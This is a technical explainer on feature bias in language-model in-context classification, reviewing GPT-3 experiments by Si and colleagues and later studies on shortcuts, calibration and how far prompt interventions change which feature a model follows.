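# The limits of prompting for overriding a language model's feature bias in classification

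## What does it mean for a language model to prefer one feature over another?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It can also classify texts without being trained for that particular task if the prompt (the text the user supplies) includes a few demonstrations, which are example texts each followed by its class. Adapting to a task this way is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

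A handful of demonstrations rarely settles what the task is. Reviews labelled 1 may all be favourable, but they may also all be short, concern films, or end in an exclamation mark. Each of these is a feature, meaning a property of a text that could decide its label. When two features fit the demonstrations equally well, the model must still label the next text, and over many texts its labels often follow one feature much more than the other. Researchers call this tendency a feature bias. The feature that the labels follow when the prompt leaves the choice open is the model's default feature. "Prefer" describes this measurable pattern in the outputs and doesn't imply that the model has wishes. The bias becomes a problem when the user intended the other feature.

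### A prompt as a classifier

Suppose a user collects sixteen reviews. Eight are favourable and end in an exclamation mark, and the user labels them 1. The other eight are unfavourable and end in a full stop, and the user labels them 0. The prompt lists all sixteen in random order, with "Input:" before each review and "Label:" before each digit. It ends with a seventeenth review whose label is left blank: "A warm, funny film that I would happily watch again." This review is favourable but ends in a full stop.

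The user compares the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "0" as the next token and takes the larger, so the model does not have to compose an answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described the same procedure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with the words "Negative" and "Positive" in place of the digits. The digits or words that stand for the classes are called label words. Bare digits are useful to an experimenter because they give no hint about which feature matters.

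The sixteen-review design comes from Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, who ran it on two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023. They write the classifier as

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \; p\big(v(y) \mid D, x\big)$$

where *D* is the set of demonstrations, *x* is the new text, *v(y)* is the label word for class *y*, and *p* is the model's probability. A different *D* gives a different classifier, though the model underneath is the same.

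### Counting which rule the model follows

Two rules get all sixteen reviews right. The first, *h*₁, assigns 1 to favourable reviews and 0 to all others. The second, *h*₂, assigns 1 to reviews ending in an exclamation mark and 0 to all others. Demonstrations are underspecified when *y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) for every one of them, where *x* is the text and *y* is its label. Adding a hundred more reviews of the same two kinds would leave them underspecified, because both rules would get those right too.

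Two features can also be tied in arithmetic. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built examples in which adding 2 to the first number gives the same answer as subtracting 2 from the second, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. They then fine-tuned a model on these examples, which means they trained it further and changed its weights. For 17 and 5, the two rules give different answers, 19 and 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta) followed the first rule on 65.3% of such tests and the second on 34.7%.

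The seventeenth review does for the review task what 17 and 5 do for the arithmetic. It is a disambiguating example, one on which the competing features give different labels: sentiment makes it a 1 and punctuation makes it a 0. A single answer is thin evidence, so Si and colleagues used 1,200 test texts for each pair of features and averaged over three random draws of demonstrations. In the running example, half the test reviews are favourable and end in a full stop, and half are unfavourable and end in an exclamation mark. The feature accuracy for a feature *h* is the share of these on which the model answers as *h* would:

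$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x) = h(x)\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of test texts, and the bracket counts 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they do not.

The accuracies on the two competing features always sum to 100%. There are only two labels, and the two features point to different labels on every test text, so the model's label always matches exactly one of them. If the model follows sentiment on 1,188 of the 1,200 reviews, it scores 99% on sentiment and 1% on punctuation. The scores of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions, were close to this, at 99.1% on sentiment and 0.9% on punctuation.

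The word "accuracy" can mislead here, because neither answer is correct until someone specifies the task. "Default" can mislead too, because Si and colleagues use it for a dataset's original label, which a model does not always favour.

A score near 50% is also ambiguous. The model may weigh both features evenly, but it would get a similar score by answering at random or by answering 1 every time. A high score does not prove that the model uses the feature itself, since a property correlated with sentiment, such as the presence of the word "great", could produce nearly the same labels.

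Counting which feature a model chooses also doesn't show how close each decision was. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, ran the same kind of test on models that read images, using pictures that combine cues from different objects, such as a photograph of one thing with the name of another written across it. Besides counting which object the model named, they measured how evenly it spread its probability over the competing objects, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (an even split). They also showed the pictures to people, who seem to have a preference of this sort too, since they named the photographed object 67.5% of the time and the written one otherwise.

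### Leaning toward a label is a different problem

A model can also favour one *label* regardless of the text it is classifying. Zhao and colleagues identified three such biases in GPT-3. Majority-label bias favours the most frequent label among the demonstrations. Recency bias favours the label nearest the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive examples and one final negative one, a small GPT-3 model classified nearly 90% of the test sentences as negative. Common-token bias favours label words that were frequent in the training text. On a dataset split evenly among fourteen topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

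These biases persist in models newer than GPT-3. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) identifies another, which arises when labels span several tokens. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones even when they fit the input equally well. Correcting for this improved results even for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When three of its four demonstrations had the verdict "Yes", it accepted 86.0% of the answers on one benchmark, where human annotators accepted 56.5%. With one "Yes" in four, it accepted 58.0%, so only the skew toward "Yes" had a clear effect, though each skew was tested with a single set of demonstrations.

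The usual remedy is calibration. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the user replaces the test review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should split its probability evenly between the two labels, but in their example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Dividing each label's probability by its probability on the meaningless input removes this bias. A review that gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative" then scores 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so its label changes to negative. In effect, calibration raises the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

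The "N/A" calibration method cannot correct a feature bias. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the standard calibration methods as one rule, which predicts the positive label when its log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other label's) exceed a reference point. The methods differ in how they choose that point. The "N/A" method uses the same point for every review under a given prompt, so it moves the cut-off without changing the order of the reviews.

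Suppose a model gives every favourable test review higher odds of a 1 than every unfavourable one. The punctuation rule assigns the opposite labels, with a 0 for all the favourable reviews and a 1 for all the unfavourable ones. The model scores 50% on punctuation if the cut-off is so low that every review gets a 1 or so high that every review gets a 0, and it does no better at any cut-off in between.

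Si and colleagues treat label biases as "orthogonal" to their question and try to remove them beforehand by using eight demonstrations per label, shuffling the order and calibrating the labels. Any remaining bias should mostly reflect the choice of feature.

### A shortcut depends on what the user wants

Much of the research on this problem uses the term "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. This definition doesn't specify who decides what counts as failing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the shortcut with an "intended solution", and its toy example shows why the second term is necessary. A network learned to classify objects by their location in the image, but the researchers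 wanted it to use shape. Both features fitted the training images, so the network could not have determined from those images which one the researchers intended.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the given examples but isn't the one the user intended. In the running example, either punctuation or sentiment can be the shortcut, depending on which one the user wants the model to classify by, even though sentiment looks like the more sensible choice. Gavrikov and colleagues take the same view of images, where a model that readily follows written text is useful for reading documents but easy to fool with a misleading caption.

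Historically, researchers worried only that models would prefer surface patterns to meaning. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers trained on a large dataset called MNLI were only checking whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The classifiers could have learned this word-overlap rule from the training data, where 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. The paper's test set, HANS, contains pairs on which the rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four classifiers that scored well on MNLI, including Google's BERT, were in most cases right on fewer than 10% of such pairs, while guessing would give 50%.

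The weakness persists in classifiers of that generation. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) again trained BERT on MNLI and got about 52% on HANS overall, against 74% for RoBERTa, a successor with stronger pretraining. They also found that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a pattern in the data. One combination of words raised the odds of a "contradiction" label tenfold, but neither classifier relied on it. Large models that work from a prompt vary widely. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 without demonstrations got all the misleading word-overlap pairs right, while Llama 2 Chat 70B got 40.7%.

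In the review example, by contrast, the user wants the model to classify by a superficial feature, but the model follows meaning. The evidence shows both preferences, sometimes in the same model. The original GPT-3 mostly classified reviews by sentiment but leaned toward surface features such as word overlap when classifying pairs of sentences.

### Four ways to ask for the other feature

A user who wants the model to classify by punctuation can try saying so in the prompt. Si and colleagues tested four prompt interventions one at a time. Each was a change to the prompt meant to make the model use the intended feature.

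- **Instruction.** A sentence at the top of the prompt asks whether the review ends in an exclamation mark or a period, and states which digit stands for which.
- **Meaningful label words.** Words that hint at the feature replace the digits, in this case "period" and "other" after the question "End punctuation?".
- **Explanations.** Each demonstration gives a reason before its label, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
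- **Disambiguating examples.** Eight of the sixteen demonstrations give way to reviews on which the features conflict, with labels that follow punctuation, so that a favourable review ending in a full stop now carries a 0.

An instruction, new label words or explanations leave the sixteen reviews unchanged, so both rules still fit them and only the surrounding wording points to punctuation. With disambiguating examples, the sentiment rule gets only eight of the sixteen right, so a conventional learning algorithm that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer mistakes would immediately switch to punctuation.

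Language models benefit from demonstrations that single out one rule. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) reports that two Qwen models were more accurate with these demonstrations than with ambiguous ones, and that the gap generally widened as the number of demonstrations grew. But language models do not behave like the conventional algorithm. In some of the GPT-3 experiments, a change of wording changed the model's behavior more than eight clear counterexamples did.

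## Which features do models prefer when the examples leave the choice open?

Before trying any prompt intervention, Si and colleagues measured the models' baseline feature preferences, using bare digits as labels and no instruction or explanation. They compared the original GPT-3 (davinci), a base model trained only to continue text, with text-davinci-002, which is instruction-tuned.

### The GPT-3 results of 2023

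The experiment covered four tasks, and in each the dataset's own label competed with one other feature at a time. The label was sentiment for film reviews from IMDb and restaurant and service reviews from Yelp, and toxicity for online comments from CivilComments. For sentence pairs from MNLI, the label was entailment, meaning whether the first sentence implies the second. For BoolQ, a set of passages with yes-or-no questions, it was the answer. Earlier research had identified many of the competing features, such as word overlap and negation words, as likely shortcuts.

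The table gives the share of test texts on which each model followed the dataset's label. A score below 50% means the model favored the competing feature.

| Dataset's label | Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0% | 98.4% |
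| Sentiment | Source (IMDb or Yelp) | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment | Genre | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment | Second sentence shorter or longer | 47.7% | 72.7% |
| Entailment | Negation words | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Answer | Question word ("is" or "do") | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| Answer | Word overlap | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| Answer | "Is x the same as y" | 34.0% | 68.0% |
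| Answer | Passage length | 37.8% | 74.6% |
| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality mentioned | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Race mentioned | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Toxicity | Religion mentioned | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | Words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |

Both models almost always labelled reviews by sentiment when the alternative was punctuation, length or a single word. But when the alternative was the review's source, a film site or a restaurant site, davinci labelled by source nearly as often as by sentiment.

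The models differed on sentence pairs. Averaged over the competing features, davinci followed entailment on 31.9% of the inference tests and text-davinci-002 on 66.1%. On question answering, the figures were 38.2% and 73.4%. The tuned model preferred these features much less strongly than it preferred sentiment, which matters because strong preferences were the hardest to change with a prompt.

The breakdown only partly supports Si and colleagues' description of davinci as generally preferring "shallow" features on sentence pairs. Most of the low inference score comes from genre, meaning whether the sentences came from government documents or from fiction or telephone conversations. Genre also counts twice in the average, because the researchers tested fiction and telephone conversations separately. Without it, davinci's average rises to about 45%. Genre is also hardly shallow in the way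 that word overlap is, since it has to do with what a text is about. Davinci was close to even on sentence length and leaned toward entailment over negation words, so word overlap is the only inference case where it clearly preferred a surface pattern. On question answering, it leaned less strongly toward the simpler feature, but did so with all four competing features.

A low score may also reflect limited ability rather than preference. Si and colleagues left out smaller models because these often do no better than chance on inference tasks. If davinci also judged entailment poorly but could easily tell a government report from a novel, it would classify by genre regardless of any preference.

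Toxicity produced averages of 45.8% and 45.9%, and Si and colleagues report no clear preference there. The average for davinci obscures its preference for length, which it followed on 63.4% of the tests, and capital letters, which it followed on 67.6%. Both models scored close to even on gender and race. Davinci did on religion as well, but text-davinci-002 followed religion on 58% of the tests. Si and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as evidence that the models treat social groups fairly.

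### Did instruction tuning make the difference?

Instruction tuning is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two models. Si and colleagues suggest that it may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) raises the same problem for comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models in general. Tuning on one inference task probably helps with others, so a base model given a few examples in its prompt is being compared with a model trained on far more. The study therefore examines how the two kinds of model's scores correlate instead of comparing them directly. If this happened with GPT-3, tuning gave text-davinci-002 practice at entailment and question answering, which may not have made it better at inferring what a user meant.

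But the two models differ in more than tuning. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 whose training data included billions of lines of source code. It then fine-tuned that model on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. Either the new pretraining data or the tuning could have changed the preference. Comparing text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002 would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not include that comparison. OpenAI scheduled both tested models for retirement on 4 January 2024 (*GPT-4 API general availability*), so nobody can now repeat the experiment on them.

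### What is known about newer models

The percentages in the table describe two retired models, and searches of the research literature up to November 2026 found no rerun of the four-task design on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests Qwen models of up to 235 billion parameters with a similar design, comparing ambiguous demonstrations with ones that identify the task. However, it measures how often the models answer correctly, not which reading they favour when the prompt is ambiguous.

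The nearest current evidence on the inference features comes from *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025), whose 2026 revision covers OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Sun and colleagues took 3,000 MNLI pairs in which the two sentences were very similar in meaning. The three correct labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) were equally common, so a model unaffected by similarity should give each about a third of the time. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" on 40.7% of the pairs and "neutral" on 24.0%. On pairs with low similarity, it answered "entailment" on 24.7% and "neutral" on 44.0%. High word overlap and a short second sentence also still push GPT-5.1 toward "entailment". Si and colleagues had set both of these features against entailment in 2023.

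These biases are modest, and they appear when the prompt already specifies that the task is inference. They show that the features still influence GPT-5.1, but not which one it would choose if the prompt left the task open.

Sun and colleagues then wrote 6,000 pairs in which five such features all point to "entailment". Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on these pairs only from 55.8% to 57.1%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 61.1% to 63.4%. Reasoning helped GPT-5.1 much more when each pair carried only three of the five features, raising its accuracy from 70.7% to 87.9%.

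The five-feature result probably overstates the weakness. In a third of the pairs, the first sentence gives a person a unisex name and a mostly male occupation, and the second refers to "he". The correct label for these pairs is "neutral" because, strictly, the first sentence doesn't establish that the person is a man. A model that takes "he" to mean the person just named, as most readers would, gets all of these pairs wrong even if it doesn't rely on word overlap or length.

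### The same features in pictures and in words

Si and colleagues used a single format for every text, so their results cannot show whether presentation affects the preference. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (2025), using Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, which accept both images and text. They took new photographs of toy blocks in various shapes and colours, so the images could not already be in the models' training data. The text version described the same blocks in phrases such as "a red cube".

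The researchers ran three kinds of test. In the first, the prompt gives a made-up name to three objects of the same shape and colour, and the model must determine whether the name also fits an object that matches them only in shape or only in colour. In the second, which closely resembles the review example, the prompt labels a green cube "dax" and a yellow sphere "fep", and the model must name a yellow cube. It answers "dax" if it classifies by shape and "fep" if it classifies by colour. In the third, the model must pick the odd one out from three to six objects. One object differs from the rest only in shape, and another only in colour. For each test, the researchers subtracted the share of choices by colour from the share by shape.

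The models leaned toward shape overall, as people do from an early age, and in the two naming tests they did so more strongly with images than with text. Allen and colleagues report this difference as t-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be chance. The three models had values of 12.5, 2.4 and 8.8, which establish that the difference exists but not how large it is in percentage points. But in the odd-one-out test, Claude leaned toward shape more strongly when it read descriptions than when it saw pictures. GPT-4o appeared to do the same, though the difference was not statistically significant.

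Word order also mattered. Models went by shape more often when the prompt mentioned shape first ("an object that has shape cube and color red") than when it mentioned color first ("an object that has color red and shape cube"), with t-statistics from 6.3 to 12.1. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may be following a convention of human language, in which speakers tend to mention what is relevant and may put the most telling property first. A photograph gives no such hint, because it always shows every property. They didn't test this explanation, but the result shows that a model's feature preference can change with how the prompt presents the features, even when the information is the same.

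### Where do the preferences come from?

Si and colleagues reached no conclusion about how the preferences arise in training. One theory is that training tends to settle on whichever feature is easiest to learn. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) explains that several features of a text often predict the next token equally well, so a model's errors fall once it has learned one of them, even if it has not learned the deeper ones.

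*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes "easiest" precise by treating learning as compression. The preferred rule *h* for a dataset *D* is the one that minimises

$$L(h) + L(D \mid h)$$

where the first term is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and the second is the number needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. Suppose that a punctuation rule takes 10 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a sentiment rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The punctuation rule gives the shorter total up to 2,475 examples, and the sentiment rule does after that. Which feature a model learns to use can therefore depend on how much data it has seen.

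Both rules fit underspecified demonstrations perfectly, so on a compression account the rule with the shorter description should win, however many examples there are. For a learner with no pretraining, that would surely be punctuation. Yet both versions of GPT-3 preferred sentiment. That account can explain this result only if pretraining had already given sentiment a short description. This is plausible for a model trained on a vast number of opinions, but the theory is about training and does not by itself explain choices made from a prompt.

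Other researchers have looked in the training data for the origin of specific preferences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between a sentence's syntax and its subject area. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on about 21,600 statements of fact. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech, so facts about countries, for instance, always had a different grammatical pattern from facts about genres. The wording was otherwise neutral and indicated only that two things were related. The pattern and the type of fact therefore coincided perfectly in the training data, much as sentiment and punctuation do in the sixteen reviews.

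The researchers then put the facts into each other's patterns. The smallest model completed 93% of the facts correctly in the pattern it had trained on and 42% in a borrowed one. The largest model did about the same, at 94% and 40%. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, 90% to 93% of completions were still "correct", which suggests that the models relied more on the form of the sentence than on its meaning. But when random words filled the pattern, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%.

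Shaib and colleagues created the correlation themselves, so their result is good evidence that training data can give a model a preference for a surface feature. Their tests of finished models are weaker evidence. When classifying tweets by sentiment, with synonyms in the instructions, GPT-4o scored 69% on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on this dataset, and they call the result speculative. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some gap would have appeared even without such a preference.

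Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe the same process in commercial assistants. Developers assemble the data for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. The examples demonstrate the behaviour but rarely show when it is inappropriate, so a model can learn to treat incidental features of a collection as cues for that behaviour. If the prompts in a coding collection happen to be formal, the model may learn to treat formal language as a sign that the user wants code. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues found such failures with an automated search, and in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, they could often trace them to particular patterns in the fine-tuning data.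 Because the search looks for the worst cases, its results are little guide to how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

Further training can also change an existing preference. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen 3 models up to 49 numerical examples of a function and asked for the next value. The predictions fitted jagged functions better than smooth ones, although part of this difference came from the measure, which favoured jagged functions even for a statistical method that assumes smoothness. After the researchers trained the models on smooth functions, the predictions shifted toward smoothness.

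It is harder to tell how much of a finished model's preferences comes from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 human-like errors of judgment, such as responding differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' instruction data. Models that shared their pretraining made more similar errors than models that shared only their instruction data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* suggests the opposite.

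A 2026 study looked at errors caused by a cue in the prompt, such as adopting an answer the user suggested. Base models almost never made these errors, even on prompts where their tuned versions did, and the base models' internal activations showed only weak signs of the tendency.

The two findings are compatible if pretraining creates a tendency that tuning brings out in behaviour. In Itzhak and colleagues' data, the pretrained models scored close to zero on several of the errors that became pronounced after tuning. But neither study measured feature bias, and the GPT-3 results suggest that the roles of pretraining and tuning differ by feature. Davinci followed sentiment over punctuation on 98.3% of the tests without any instruction tuning. The preference for entailment over genre appeared only in text-davinci-002, which added instruction tuning and new pretraining data at the same time.

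## How far do instructions, label words, explanations and clarifying examples move the preference?

After measuring the baselines, Si and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the four prompt interventions separately. They wrote one version of each to favour the dataset's label and another to favour the competing feature, then measured how much accuracy on the intended feature changed from its baseline. They skipped tests pushing the models toward sentiment because both models already preferred it.

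### The wording of the prompts

In the prompts for final punctuation, the instruction is to "predict whether the review ends with an exclamation mark ('!') or period ('.')". The label words, "other" and "period", name only one of the two marks.

The explanations follow a fixed template: "The review ends with an exclamation mark ('!'). Therefore, the answer is 1." Every demonstration has an explanation between the review and the label, so the model also writes one for the test review before labelling it. If it correctly writes that the review ends with a period, it only has to complete "Therefore, the answer is" with a 0. With the other three interventions, the model gives the label without writing an explanation first.

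Disambiguating examples add no wording and only replace eight of the sixteen demonstrations.

### The average effects

The table gives the average accuracy on the intended feature, with the change from the baseline in brackets. The last two columns leave out the review datasets.

| Intervention | davinci, toward competing feature | text-davinci-002, toward competing feature | davinci, toward dataset's label | text-davinci-002, toward dataset's label |
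|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 46.9% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Label words | 62.5% (+15.6) | 54.9% (+24.4) | 51.4% (+11.9) | 66.2% (+7.1) |
| Instruction | 44.5% (−2.4) | 54.7% (+24.2) | 41.1% (+1.6) | 71.3% (+12.2) |
| Explanations | 61.2% (+14.3) | 64.3% (+33.8) | 53.9% (+14.4) | 66.0% (+6.9) |
| Disambiguating examples | 65.5% (+18.6) | 51.6% (+21.1) | 52.4% (+12.9) | 68.5% (+9.4) |

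Instructions hardly helped davinci, the base model, and sometimes backfired. When the prompt included an instruction to label reviews by source (film site or restaurant site), davinci's use of source fell from 43.9% to 22.4%. The same instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of source from 7.6% to 98.9%. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since davinci was trained only to continue text and text-davinci-002 was trained to follow instructions.

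On reviews, however, the tuned model, text-davinci-002, responded less to disambiguating examples than davinci did. Eight examples raised average use of the competing feature by 36.9 points in text-davinci-002 and 42.9 in davinci. For punctuation alone, text-davinci-002's use rose only from 0.9% to 2.0%, while davinci's use rose from 1.7% to 26.9%.

Three of the tuned model's four averages for the competing feature end close to an even split, but the scores vary widely in the breakdown by feature. Of the 70 usable scores for text-davinci-002 in this direction, ten are above 90%, so the intervention worked almost completely, while 31 are below 50%, so the model still followed the dataset's label more often than the feature the prompt asked for.

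Si and colleagues conclude that interventions work best when the model already favours the intended feature or has no strong bias. Their final scores support this, but they define effectiveness as the increase over the baseline, and that was larger on reviews, where the bias was strongest, than on toxicity, where text-davinci-002 had no clear preference. The interventions raised average scores for the competing features by 33 to 46 points on reviews, to between 35.5% and 48.3%, and by 14 to 32 points on toxicity, to between 68.3% and 86.5%.

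### Source against punctuation

The reviews are a good test of the predicted effects of a strong bias, because text-davinci-002 began with a strong preference for sentiment over every competing feature. The table shows the model's accuracy on each competing feature when the prompt asked for that feature.

| Intended feature | Baseline | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
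|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Contains "food" or "nice" | 2.2% | – | 31.4% | 32.6% | 34.3% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | – | 49.5% | 2.0% |

(The two dashes stand for results whose published scores do not add up to 100%.)

Three of the four interventions switched the model almost entirely from sentiment to source. When the alternative to sentiment was punctuation, disambiguating examples and label words had almost no effect. The model's initial preference for sentiment was slightly weaker over source (92.4%) than over punctuation (99.1%), but that cannot explain so wide a gap. Its initial preference for sentiment over length was 98.6%, nearly as strong as over punctuation, yet label words raised the preference for length to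 72.3%.

Even a weak bias can be hard to override. On sentence pairs with no intervention, text-davinci-002 followed word overlap rather than entailment on 39.2% of the tests, so its bias toward entailment was weaker than its bias with any of the review features. The best intervention, disambiguating examples, raised the rate to 51.9%, while label words and the instruction lowered it to 36.1% and 35.4%. The strength of a model's default preference is therefore not enough to predict whether a prompt will override it. The result may also depend on whether the model can detect the other feature.

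The 49.5% for punctuation under explanations may not be even a partial success. Half of the test reviews end in each mark, so a model that wrote "ends with a period" every time would score 50% without using punctuation to tell any two reviews apart. Some of davinci's results are similarly unclear. With explanations about word overlap, it scored 50.0% on sentence pairs and 50.1% on question answering, down from 69.5% and 58.9%. We can't tell from these scores alone whether it stopped using the feature or gave nearly every text the same label.

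### When the default feature is the shortcut

When a user wants davinci to classify by entailment, its preference for genre is a shortcut that the user has to override. With no intervention, the model followed entailment on only 11.5% of the tests.

The instruction explained the inference task and asked davinci to answer 1 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. It raised entailment accuracy to 13.5%. Explanations raised it to 20.9%. Using the label words "yes" and "no" after the question "Entailed?" raised it to 28.5%. Disambiguating examples raised it the most, to 53.4%.

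Even that last figure is about what the model would get by guessing, so it doesn't show that the model used entailment. Davinci's other tests of this kind had similar results. When Si and colleagues used disambiguating examples to favour entailment, toxicity or the answer to a question, 12 of the 13 scores ended between 48% and 56%, whether they had started above or below that range. The examples appear to have weakened the competing feature without getting the model to use the intended one. The same number of examples favouring genre raised davinci's use of it to 93.5%, so the model could act on disambiguating examples when they supported a feature it already used.

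Text-davinci-002, the tuned model, used entailment more than the base model did from the start, choosing it over genre 65.9% of the time, and it responded differently to the interventions. The instruction raised its use of entailment the most, to 86.1%, followed by disambiguating examples at 79.2%, explanations at 75.9% and label words at 74.9%. When the prompt asked for genre instead, label words such as "government" and "fiction" raised its use of genre from 34.1% to 96.6%. For this pair of features, prompting could get the tuned model to use mostly whichever feature was requested, but could reliably get the base model to use only genre.

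### How much depends on the words themselves?

Si and colleagues explain the uneven results mainly by the kind of feature. They find that features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap, are difficult to influence "across all conditions", but their results contain exceptions. Label words brought the use of review length to 72.3% in text-davinci-002, and explanations raised the use of comment length from 54.1% to 96.4% for online comments. For questions beginning with "is" or "do", the label words "be" and "do" raised the use of the opening word from 20.3% to 99.9%. The instruction lowered it to 16.5%, and disambiguating examples raised it only to 31.1%.

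A closer look at the label words suggests another factor. For some features the researchers found distinctive words, such as "short" and "long" or "Muslim" and "Christian". For others they asked a question and used "yes" and "no", as in "Overlap?" or "Negation?". Among the features with usable scores, the distinctive words raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by an average of 47 points, and "yes" and "no" raised it by about 1. Davinci shows the same division, with an average gain of 26 points from distinctive words and a loss of 4 from "yes" and "no". (These averages leave out gender and sexuality, which the published results combine although one had distinctive words and the other had "yes" and "no".)

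One possible reason is that "yes" and "no" suit the default feature as well as they suit word overlap. After a passage and a yes-or-no question, "yes" is a natural answer to the question, even when "Overlap?" comes between the two. In the question-answering tests, that wording lowered text-davinci-002's use of word overlap from 28.7% to 21.5%.

This is not a controlled comparison. Si and colleagues added questions where a single word could not easily express the feature, so the features with "yes" and "no" labels may be harder. Punctuation had distinctive label words, but the preference hardly moved. Still, the pattern is strong enough to suggest that when label words fail for a feature, the cause may often be the particular words chosen rather than label words in general.

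More recent work on the internals of models helps explain how label words could have an effect of their own. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three base models of three to four billion parameters as they sorted sentences into two classes. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the models had nothing to go on except the demonstrations. Gao and Gao traced what happened in three steps:

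1. As the model reads a demonstration, some of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) write the class of the sentence into the representation of the label that follows it.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, it works out that sentence's class.
3. Other heads find the earlier labels with a matching class and copy them into the answer.

To check this, they replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the other class and kept its label. The model's margin for the correct answer (the difference between the log-probabilities of the two labels) fell by 2.87. When they instead used a different sentence of the same class and length, the margin changed by only 0.08. So almost all of each demonstration's effect on the answer came from the class of its sentence.

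When Gao and Gao used words that named the classes as labels, the same mechanism carried the part of the margin that depended on the demonstrations, but not the part that depended on the words' meaning. Meaningful label words can therefore influence the answer independently of the demonstrations, which would fit the cases where two well-chosen words moved the preference more than eight counterexamples did. But Gao and Gao did not test features that conflicted with each other or study instructions, so the connection to the 2023 results is only suggestive.

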